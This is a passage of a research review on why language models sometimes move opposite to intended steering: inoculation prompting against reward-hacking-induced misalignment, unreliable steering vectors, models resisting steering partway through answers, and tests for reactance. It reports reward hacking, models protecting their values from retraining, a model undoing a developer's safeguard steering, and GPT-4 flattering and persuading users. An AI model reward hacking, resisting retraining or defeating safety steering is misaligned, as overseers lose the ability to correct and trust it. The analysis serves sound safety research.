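The evidence for inoculation prompts is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiments with four open models and, as Jose and Stastny note, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A commenter on their post pointed out that the prompt "please hack" had produced the highest average misalignment. The person who replied agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

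When Golechha and colleagues described the reward hacks in the prompt, even the most misaligned models had overall misalignment scores of only 4% to 6%. Rates this low make a benefit hard to detect, so this replication neither confirms the benefit of inoculation nor shows that it backfires. It does give some support to the warning about documents, because training on documents that merely described reward hacks made two of the four models more misaligned before they had learned to cheat.

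### Is this reverse psychology?

In inoculation prompting, the developer requests bad behavior during training, and the model learns to give the bad answers that were requested. It behaves better only after the request is gone. Reverse psychology also involves asking for the opposite of what you want, but it relies on people resisting the request, whereas the model follows it.

The inoculation prompt is often the strongest trigger for bad behavior, and the prompts that the model already obeys tend to work best. If reverse psychology explained the effect, the model would behave better than usual when the request is present, and the best prompts would be the ones it is most inclined to defy. Preventative steering also does not require an instruction that a model could defy.

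Tan and colleagues also found that an inoculation prompt can work without requesting or permitting anything. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in Spanish capitals, with one of these sentences in every prompt. "You are Bob" reduced how much Spanish the model learned to use in general, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, for reasons that remain unclear. Since neither sentence mentions Spanish or capitals, the effect must come from what the model had learned to associate with the names.

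## Why do steering vectors push some inputs the wrong way?

A steering vector can push an input the wrong way because it is an average over many training examples, and that average may not match how the model represents the behavior on a particular input. It can also have side effects, such as a pull toward answer "B" in a multiple-choice test. In one widely used group of tests, steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way. A large model can also recover from steering partway through an answer, but this only brings its output back toward normal.

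### How researchers build and test a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for impatience, a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a question that offers $100 after a week (option A) or $10 now (option B). The researcher shows the model this question twice, once with "B" as the answer and once with "A", and records the activations at one layer each time. The two texts differ only in their last letter, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what they share.

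The steering vector v is the average of these differences (impatient minus patient) over all the training questions. The impatient option is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, because otherwise the vector might capture the difference between the two letters instead of between impatience and patience. To steer the model, the researcher adds λv at the same layer.

The behavior score m is the model's raw score for the impatient answer minus its raw score for the patient one. Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of m against the multiplier λ. They used multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, but three are enough for an example with invented figures.

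| Input | m at λ = −1 | m at λ = 0 | m at λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Second question | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Because these multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of λ × m divided by the sum of λ². The slope for the first question is (1.0 + 0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.1. The slope for the second is (−1.0 + 0 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.6, so that question is anti-steerable. If the model can answer only A or B, setting λ to 1 lowers the chance of the impatient answer to the second question from 67% to 45%. The average slope across the two questions is still +0.25.

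### Datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way

Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic study of these slopes, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Most datasets contained 1,000 questions about a single trait, such as a religious belief, a desire for power or a willingness to accept a new goal.

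In datasets that steered well, the slopes tended to cluster around one positive value. In datasets that steered badly, they more often formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster lay below zero. The impatience dataset was one of those with two clusters.

A poor choice of layer does not seem to be the cause. Tan and colleagues tried every layer, then repeated the search on the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer was nearly always the same. The model mattered less than the dataset. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The pattern also held for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, so it is not limited to one model size.

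### The effect of "A", "B", "Yes" and "No"

Whether a vector pushes an input the wrong way depends partly on which answer letter stands for the behavior. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked much better when that letter was, for example, B rather than A, though the favored letter varied between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering toward "Yes" generally worked better than steering toward "No".

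An invented example shows how this could make half of the inputs anti-steerable. Suppose each unit of λ raises the score for the impatient answer by 0.4 and the score for "B" by 1.0, whatever "B" means. The slope is then 0.4 + 1.0 = +1.4 when B is the impatient answer and 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 when A is. If each letter is the impatient answer half of the time, the slopes form two clusters and half of the inputs move the wrong way, although the average slope is still +0.4.

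Balancing the letters in the training data did not prevent this bias. Balancing should keep the direct difference between "A" and "B" out of the average, but later layers may still turn the vector into a push toward one of them. Correcting for a model's general preference for "B" would not help either, because that preference raises the score for "B" by the same amount at every λ, whereas this bias changes the slope.

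The option letters (A or B) and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. Ordinary conversations don't have lettered options, so the failure rates in these tests may not apply to them. But other superficial features of a request could have a similar effect, and Tan and colleagues suspect that more such biases exist.

Changing the prompt can also weaken a vector. Tan and colleagues built vectors under a standard system prompt, then used them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well under the standard prompt mostly still worked, but somewhat less well on average. They tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model toward behavior it doesn't already show.

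### When the training examples disagree

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would produce more reliable vectors. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, each with a different combination of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. For each of 36 datasets, they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores with steering at λ = 1 to its scores without steering, which directly tests for a boomerang effect.

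All seven types of prompt helped on average, and none was clearly the best. But 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt, and 3% to 50% did depending on the dataset. These figures count any decrease in m, however small. Random sampling cannot have caused the decreases, because the researchers read the scores directly. On the six datasets that steered worst, vectors from some types of prompt also lowered the average score.

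The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same datasets but not always on the same inputs. Braun found that for some pairs of prompt types, the inputs that one vector steered well were often those that the other steered badly. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the input.

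Steering was more likely to succeed when the training examples agreed with one another. In a model with only two activations, three training questions might give the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and all three point roughly that way. If the differences were instead (4, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), the average would be about (0.67, 0). Its cosine similarity is 1 with the first difference but −0.45 with the other two, so the steering vector would point partly away from the trait as it appears in two of the three questions.

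Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between the training differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations were further apart along the vector's direction, relative to the spread within each group, a measure similar to the d used in psychology.

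However, vectors do not necessarily steer better when the differences agree more. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts increased the agreement but did not improve steering. This may be because every difference then included the effect of the same instruction, even if that effect had little to do with how the model answers ordinary questions.

Some evidence also suggests that separation does not predict success. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering. But it did not divide the difference by the spread, and two groups with distant averages can still overlap if both vary widely. It also scored how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, which depends partly on how strongly the model showed it before steering. *Signatures of Steerability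 in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) accounts for the spread and considers several measures of agreement and separation as possible predictors.

Braun concludes that the model does not represent some behaviors along a single direction. If so, adding the same vector to every input cannot steer those behaviors reliably, and better training examples will bring only limited improvement.

### Removing the most sensitive part of a vector

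Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace many failures to a small part of the steering vector. They start with a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a word that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment:

L(v) = average of −log p(signal word, with v added)

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of this loss changes as v moves in a given direction. A small change to v has a small, steady effect in a direction with low curvature, but in one with high curvature, which Azizi and colleagues call sharp, the effect can change abruptly and vary from one input to another. The sharpest direction they found in each test had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest.

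They remove the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. If e₁ to e₁₅ are arrows of length 1 in those directions, the cleaned vector is

v_clean = v − [(e₁ · v) e₁ + … + (e₁₅ · v) e₁₅]

The removed part typically makes up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. For example, the vector (0.98, 0.20) has a squared length of about 1, and its second entry contributes 0.04, or 4%. Removing that entry barely changes the vector's direction. But if the curvature is 1 along the first direction and 100 along the second, the second entry contributes 0.04 × 100 = 4 to the curvature along the vector, and the first contributes only 0.96.

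Azizi and colleagues tested the cleaned vectors on sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In open-ended answers, the cleaned vector did better than the standard one in all 25 combinations of model, task and layer. The most striking results came from vectors meant to make the models refuse harmful requests more often. The ranges in the table cover several layers.

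| Model | Refusals without steering | With the standard vector | With the cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B, one layer | 52% | 68% | 88% |

(The figures for Mistral come from a judge model, because the keyword search that the researchers used for the other two missed many of its refusals.)

The standard vector backfired in Qwen and Llama. Each condition had only 50 answers, but at the worst layer Qwen's refusals fell from 39 to 18, a drop too large to be due to chance. The cleaned vector raised refusals above their original level in both models.

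A cleaned vector that does better than the standard one does not always do better than no steering. In the sycophancy tests, cleaning mostly limited the harm that the standard vector did to honesty. In one of these tests, the researchers varied how many directions they removed from Llama's vector. The best setting only matched the unsteered model, and removing 25 directions was worse than removing none.

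Reversing the standard refusal vectors did not solve the problem, so they were not simply pointing backward. At one layer of Qwen, refusals fell from 78% to 44% with the standard vector and to 68% with its opposite. At one layer of Llama, they fell from 62% to 24% and 38%, respectively. Pushing hard in either direction seems to have disrupted the models' normal refusals.

The standard vector may have failed partly because it was applied too strongly. The refusal tests used a multiplier of 5, over three times the largest that Tan and colleagues used. In a separate test with a multiplier of 1, the standard vector at the same layer of Qwen raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 16%. The prompts and scoring were different, but this suggests that the vector points toward refusal and fails when it is too strong. The main experiment used only one multiplier for each task, so it does not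 show whether using the standard vector with a smaller multiplier would have worked as well as cleaning it.

### An anti-steer rate without a baseline

Azizi and colleagues also report that steering with only the sharp part of the vector reversed behavior in all 36 combinations they tested, with "anti-steer rates" of 53% to 100%. These rates do not measure boomerang effects, because they do not subtract the model's behavior without steering. The researchers looked only at the first word of each steered answer and calculated

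Δ = p(word for the desired behavior) − p(word for the opposite behavior)

An input counted as anti-steered whenever Δ was below zero. If steering raised Δ from −0.30 to −0.10, the input still counted as anti-steered even though the model had moved the right way. Random vectors had anti-steering rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, which suggests that Δ was often negative before any steering. The signal words were also imperfect. The one for refusal was "I", which can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help".

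The rates therefore cannot show how many of the anti-steerable inputs in earlier studies were due to sharp directions. The open-ended tests are better evidence that these directions cause harm, because they include answers without steering. It is also unknown whether cleaning works in larger models, or on inputs that differ from the 12 prompts used to estimate the curvature.

### A model that returns to the topic

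Steering can also lose some of its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet. While each model answered, they strengthened an internal feature for an unrelated topic. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

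In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. In 3.8% of all trials, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in design and training. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the topic without saying so.

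Several controls support the finding. In 7,892 trials without steering, the models never restarted. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts at nearly the same rate (3.6%), so the result does not depend on one way of choosing the steering direction. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B well above the rest.

### Does the model detect the steering?

The model may only be reacting to the text it has written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B continue the off-topic openings of steered answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts helped. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to make a successful one less likely.

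Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Relevant text the model has already written may keep the rest of the answer on topic. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 answers in which the model had recovered.

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No relevant text beforehand | 8.7 |
| After relevant text of similar length from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
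| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text raised the score by about 22 points, roughly half of the 46-point gain after a real correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction itself may be especially helpful context, or that it may activate other internal processes. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the 447 answers were chosen for successful recovery and the continuations in the second row were not.

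Some internal features contribute to the restarts. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that did not. Switching these features off reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of trials, while switching off similar features chosen at random did not. But only about half of the 26 were more active in off-topic text, so they are not simply detectors of a wrong topic.

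### Making recovery more common

A prompt can make restarts much more frequent. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved its answer in 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without this instruction.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on artificial examples in which an off-topic passage was followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and a new attempt. They excluded the off-topic passage from the loss so that the model would learn only to recover. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Training the model while the steering is on might work better, but the researchers did not try this.

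### Recovery is not reversal

When a model recovers, the effect of steering shrinks toward zero, whereas in a reversal it passes zero and continues in the opposite direction. The probability answer's score rose from 0 to 75, most of the way to the average of about 91 out of 100 for unsteered answers to the everyday questions, though the answer still contained an irrelevant reference to optics. A boomerang effect would have required the steered model to write less about body positions than it would have without steering, which was practically impossible because a normal explanation of probability does not mention them.

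Recovery could still be a problem for people who use steering to make a model safer. A developer might strengthen a feature for honesty or caution, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish this from a harmful change to its activations. The same process that protects the model from an attacker could then weaken the developer's safeguard. Prompting the model to resist distraction might make this worse.

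This is only a possibility so far. The experiments used concrete, irrelevant topics, and the researchers left out more abstract features because models struggle to recognize the effects of such features as abnormal. If restarts depend on visibly off-topic text, a vector that makes answers slightly more cautious may rarely trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues have not yet tested steering toward honesty or other traits that matter for safety.

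## Is any of this reactance?

There is little evidence so far that reactance, or anything that works like it, makes language models do the opposite of what people want. Reactance predicts that more forceful wording will reduce compliance, that a threat to the model's freedom to choose will have an effect even if the wording stays the same, and that the effect will depend on who makes the demand. Researchers have only partly tested each prediction. Models do respond to these details, but mostly not in the way reactance predicts.

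### Does forceful wording reduce compliance?

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of reactance in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tested 20 models for 30 human biases. In each test, a model played a manager and answered two versions of the same prompt. For reactance, one version used more threatening wording, following Dillard and Shen's work on people. A score between −1 and 1 compares the two answers, and 0 means the wording made no difference.

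Reactance ranked 25th of the 30 biases by average score, well below the framing effect, which averaged 0.41. The test compared only two wordings, so it could not have shown a boomerang effect even if the score had been high.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested seven verbs in a rule, ranging from "requires" and "mandates" to "recommends" and "encourages". If the models showed reactance, the stronger verbs should have reduced compliance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS followed the rule every time, whichever verb was used. Qwen 3.5 complied less with only one verb, the mild "encouraged", and only when there was no penalty for breaking the rule. In that case it complied in 16 of 25 trials (64%). These two models were among the most obedient, so others might be more sensitive to the verb.

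The word for the penalty mattered more. In models sensitive to penalties, calling the penalty a "charge" led to much less compliance than calling it a "fine", with a gap of 36 points in Gemini for a medium-sized penalty. "Fine" is the more coercive word, so this is also the opposite of what reactance predicts. A charge may sound like a price the agent is allowed to pay.

More emphatic prohibitions do not always work worse. In the word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues, an instruction with "never" lowered compliance less than one with "avoid", while another with "avoid" worked almost as well as the positive version. Just making the positive instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points.

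One result looks more like reactance, but differences between languages count against that reading. *Imperative Interference* (2026) reports that rewriting some of the commands in a system prompt as statements of fact helped models follow both those instructions and the ones left as commands. Commands reinforced one another in English, competed in Spanish and did neither in French. A general resistance to orders would not make English commands reinforce one another. The paper suggests that models have learned how much force the imperative carries in different communities.

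Experiments comparing polite and rude prompts have found small, inconsistent effects. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. GPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5, but the differences were small and several were not statistically significant. The earlier comparison of "Please" with "I order you" found no average difference in GPT-4o.

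Some evidence that politeness helps also comes from very old models. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a study in which polite prompts made DistilGPT2's output 14.1% more sophisticated, but points out that the model dates from 2019 and has only 82 million parameters.

Accuracy is a poor measure of reactance because a wrong answer to a history question is not an act of defiance. Insults are also a poor test for reactance because they do not take away a choice.

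### Does pressure push models the other way?

A better test is to press a model toward a conclusion and check whether it moves away. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) cites Brehm's theory and separates the effect of new evidence on a model's judgment from the effect of pressure. Each of its 36 scenarios includes a claim for the model to judge. In one, the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics, and the symptoms fit either a viral or a bacterial infection. The evidence is a lab culture that grew harmful bacteria. The pressure is a statement that the clinic director expects a prescription before the holiday closure, which adds no medical facts. In the control condition, the director only asks to hear the final decision.

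The evidence and pressure supported the claim in half the scenarios and opposed it in the other half. The models gave a probability from 0 to 100, chose between "oppose", "uncertain" and "support", or recommended an action on a five-level scale. The table shows the effect of pressure, which is positive when answers moved toward the conclusion being pressed. For choices and actions, the effect is the share of comparisons in which pressure moved the answer toward that conclusion, minus the share in which it moved the answer away.

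| Model | Probability | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.6 points | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.6 points | +0.02 | −0.02 |

One model, Llama, therefore moved away from the position it was being pushed toward, but only when it reported probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is −13.8 to −3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama's choices and actions barely changed, while Qwen's followed the pressure.

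Llama's reversal probably isn't reactance, because new evidence, such as a lab result, often had the same effect without threatening anyone's freedom. When the evidence counted against a claim, Llama often gave the claim a higher probability. Its probabilities may have reflected how strong the case material was instead of how likely the claim was. Llama also gave the least consistent probabilities for a claim and its opposite, and its answers to the same prompt typically varied by about 12 points, while Qwen's did not vary at all at least half of the time.

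The choice of control can make pressure appear to have the opposite effect. In a separate run with Qwen, Guo and Cui tried a control in which the director asked the panel to record whichever decision the materials supported. Pressure seemed to push Qwen's choices away from the pressed conclusion when compared with this control (−0.13), but toward that conclusion when compared with the neutral control (+0.08). The results differed because the request to follow the materials had itself changed Qwen's answers.

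Guo and Cui also told models not to change their judgment just because someone with authority or a financial interest wanted them to. To see whether this made the models steadier, they measured both the direction and the size of each change. Suppose pressure moves two answers by +10 and 0 points without the instruction, and by +2 and −12 with it. The average change goes from +5 to −5, which looks like successful resistance, but the average size of the change rises from 5 to 7.

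Guo and Cui found this pattern in the probabilities reported by Gemma3-12B. An instruction to resist pressure lowered the average movement toward the pressed conclusion by 9.0 points but raised the average size of the changes by 6.7 points, so some of Gemma's answers had started to move against the pressure. Guo and Cui call this reactance, but they use the word only for the direction of movement. Gemma may have followed the instruction too far, which would be overcorrection. The test used 12 scenarios and one level of pressure, so it does not show whether a more forceful demand would have produced a larger reversal.

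### Does a threatened freedom matter?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) manipulated perceived choice directly to test for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the essay's position, especially if they think they chose to write it. Someone who was ordered to write it can attribute the conflict to the order.

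Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about an unrelated topic in statistics. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the choice condition, the prompt said that GPT-4o could freely choose which side to argue, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to the researchers. In the other condition, the prompt demanded one side. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the average after the unrelated essay, in standard deviations, based on 900 runs.

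| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The ratings moved further when the prompt offered a choice, a statistically significant difference for both essays. The shifts were also large in absolute terms. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

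This is the best evidence that the offer of a choice can affect a model, but it is not a boomerang effect. In Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, the students who expected more orders moved away from the side they had to argue, whereas GPT-4o moved toward its assigned side even when it had no choice. Reactance could still have made that shift smaller than when it had a choice, but dissonance could also explain the difference. The prompt that offered a choice was also more courteous and gave a reason for the request, and either of these could have affected the ratings.

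Lehr and colleagues tested one other explanation, that GPT-4o wrote better essays when given a choice and that these essays then influenced it more. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and controlling for its ratings barely changed the results.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that dissonance requires an action of one's own. They repeated the first of the two studies, but sometimes supplied the essay in the user's message instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Apparently, a positive text about Putin is enough to make later text about him more positive, whoever wrote it.

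This undermines the claim that the basic shift reflects dissonance, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and orders. They argue instead that models often respond to small changes in wording and that the effect of choice may be another example. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data that they believe refute the criticism. They also say they always claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

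### Does the source matter?

The same message can have different effects depending on its supposed source. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then showed each model a position it had not favored and described it as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o switched to that position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The differences were much smaller in newer models. In GPT-5.4, the gap between positions attributed to itself and to another AI was 5 percentage points.

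These figures show that some sources influence models more than others, but they count only how often a model adopted the position, so they would miss any cases in which a model moved away from it.

Wang and Koch also varied how far the new position was from the model's own. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way toward a nearby position and 7% to 24% of the way toward a distant one. On average, then, distant arguments still worked, whereas Hovland's group had thought that messages too far from an audience's views were likely to boomerang.

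Group pressure produced something closer to a reversal in two of the seven models tested. Each model answered a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answered again. When all three copies disagreed with the model, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini became more confident in their first answers, by 22 and 25 percentage points. The other five models became less confident.

Answering a second time could raise confidence by itself, and no model answered twice without reading the arguments, so this may not be a boomerang effect. The size of the gains is also hard to explain. With one supporter and two opponents, GPT-5.4-mini gained 39 points on average, so its average confidence must have started at 61% or below. Yet Wang and Koch report that DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest starting confidence of any model, at about 69%. The group test must therefore have had a different baseline.

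*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports a clearer reversal. Adding a prefix that invoked a lawyer or a supreme court made Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma and Apertus refuse more requests on sensitive topics. On average, the supreme court prefix raised refusals more than the lawyer prefix did. In French, for example, Llama's refusals on sexual topics rose from 17 to 112. Qwen 3 almost never refused, with or without a prefix.

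The prefix backfires for a court that adds it to get help with its work. This looks like reactance, since the more powerful source met with more refusals, but safety training could also explain it. Mentioning a court may make a request sound more like a crime, and people who try to get around a model's rules often claim special authority, so the models could have learned to refuse in both cases. A useful test would be to have the court ask the model to refuse. If reactance is the cause, the model should then refuse less, which the other explanations don't predict.

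Social persuasion generally makes models more compliant, which is the opposite of a boomerang effect. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that it raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

### When GPT-4 defended its answers

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If they pushed further, it apologized and flattered them but kept its conclusion. After more challenges, it used a wider range of arguments and appeals to its own credibility.

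GPT-4's behavior does not look much like reactance. In people, reactance involves anger and negative thoughts about the message, whereas GPT-4 apologized and often told the consultants they were right. Many of the prompts also asked it to clarify or justify its answer, and in those cases it was doing what the user asked when it gave more arguments.

"Persuasion" fairly describes what the answers did, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote them. The most plausible cause is a learned style. The researchers say that GPT-4 was trained to be engaging, and a polite, confident defense fits that training. The study had no comparison without challenges, so we can't tell whether the challenges made GPT-4 more committed to its answers. The consultants who kept pushing may also have been the ones whose early challenges had failed.

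### Learned reactance, or only a similar result?

A model could reproduce human reactance without having any feelings about freedom. Its training text describes many people who resent orders, argue with officials or do what someone has forbidden. A model that predicts text well might learn that defiance often follows a controlling demand. If so, psychologists' findings about reactance would help predict when models resist, and offering models a choice might make them more cooperative.

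The other possibility is that these effects resemble reactance only in their result. Priming, likelihood displacement and badly aimed steering vectors can all reverse a model's behavior without threatening a freedom. Even Llama-3.3-70B's resistance to steering began without a demand that it could resist. There is evidence that some models act to protect their values from retraining, but a model could do this to serve those values, without having a general tendency to resist control.

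Models do not automatically pick up human tendencies from the text they are trained on. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. The effect is about 35 percentage points in people, but it was essentially zero in the model in every condition. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that human and model answers clearly diverged when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

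A model can also reproduce a human effect because it recognizes the experiment. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt presented it as a replication of Asch's study. It often gave the right answer first, then wrote that it would go along with the others. Two Llama models ignored the group in both cases.

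Bose did not test reactance, but the same problem could arise in experiments that do. A model whose training data covered reactance theory might disobey an order because the prompt resembles a reactance experiment, and then behave quite differently in ordinary use.

The evidence so far favors the view that these reversals resemble reactance only in their result. Most have simpler explanations, and more forceful wording does not reliably make them larger. But no experiment has yet varied force, choice and source together, so learned reactance remains possible.

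### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment can test for learned reactance by naming the same things in every prompt while varying choice, force and source. Suppose a model is about to write a travel article recommending either the mountains or the coast. Every prompt names both places equally often, so any priming should be the same throughout. The prompts differ in three ways:

- **Choice:** The prompt says that the model can decide which place to recommend, or that the magazine always decides.
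- **Force:** The editor would prefer the mountains if that is all right, or says that the model must recommend them.
- **Source:** The editor is an experienced travel writer, or a stranger with no relevant knowledge.

Some prompts contain no request and serve as a baseline. The researcher then asks the model which place is better before it writes anything, because Cummins and colleagues showed that an essay can change later ratings no matter who wrote it. Measuring preference is also more informative than measuring compliance, since most models would follow such a simple order.

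The table shows invented results that would support reactance. The figures are the probability that the model prefers the mountains.

| Who decides | No request | Polite request | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| The magazine | 50% | 55% | 53% |

When the decision belongs to the model, the order lowers the preference to 15 points below the baseline, which is a boomerang effect. To see whether freedom matters apart from the wording, the researcher compares the effect of force in the two rows:

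(35 − 55) − (53 − 55) = −18 points

If the order lowered both rows by the same amount, this difference would be zero, and harsh wording alone would explain the result. Reactance also predicts a smaller drop when the order comes from the experienced travel writer. The researcher should repeat the test with requests for the coast, to check whether the model moves away from whichever place the editor demands.

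The researcher can use two of Bose's controls to test whether the model is only acting out a familiar experiment. The first is to mention reactance in only some of the prompts, and the second is to replace the mountains and the coast with invented places.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The pattern appears with invented places and no mention of reactance | The model has learned a general pattern like human reactance |
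| The pattern appears only when the prompt mentions reactance | The model is acting out an experiment it has read about |
| Orders backfire equally whoever decides | The likeness to reactance is only in the outcome |
| Orders do not backfire | There is no boomerang effect to explain |

The prompts should be closely matched in length and word order, because these can also affect compliance. A researcher can vary force by adding one short sentence and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, much as *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) puts an emotional sentence of five to eight words before each question. The researcher should also count refusals separately. Bose's software at first recorded them as unreadable answers because it did not recognize curly apostrophes, and this error hid the main result of one experiment.

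## How should people who steer models guard against reversals?

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training. It describes two remedies, a ban in one model's prompt and changes to the training of later models, but does not include the comparison that would show whether the ban worked.

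### How the goblins spread

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that setting.

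The cause was a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward favored the answers with those words.

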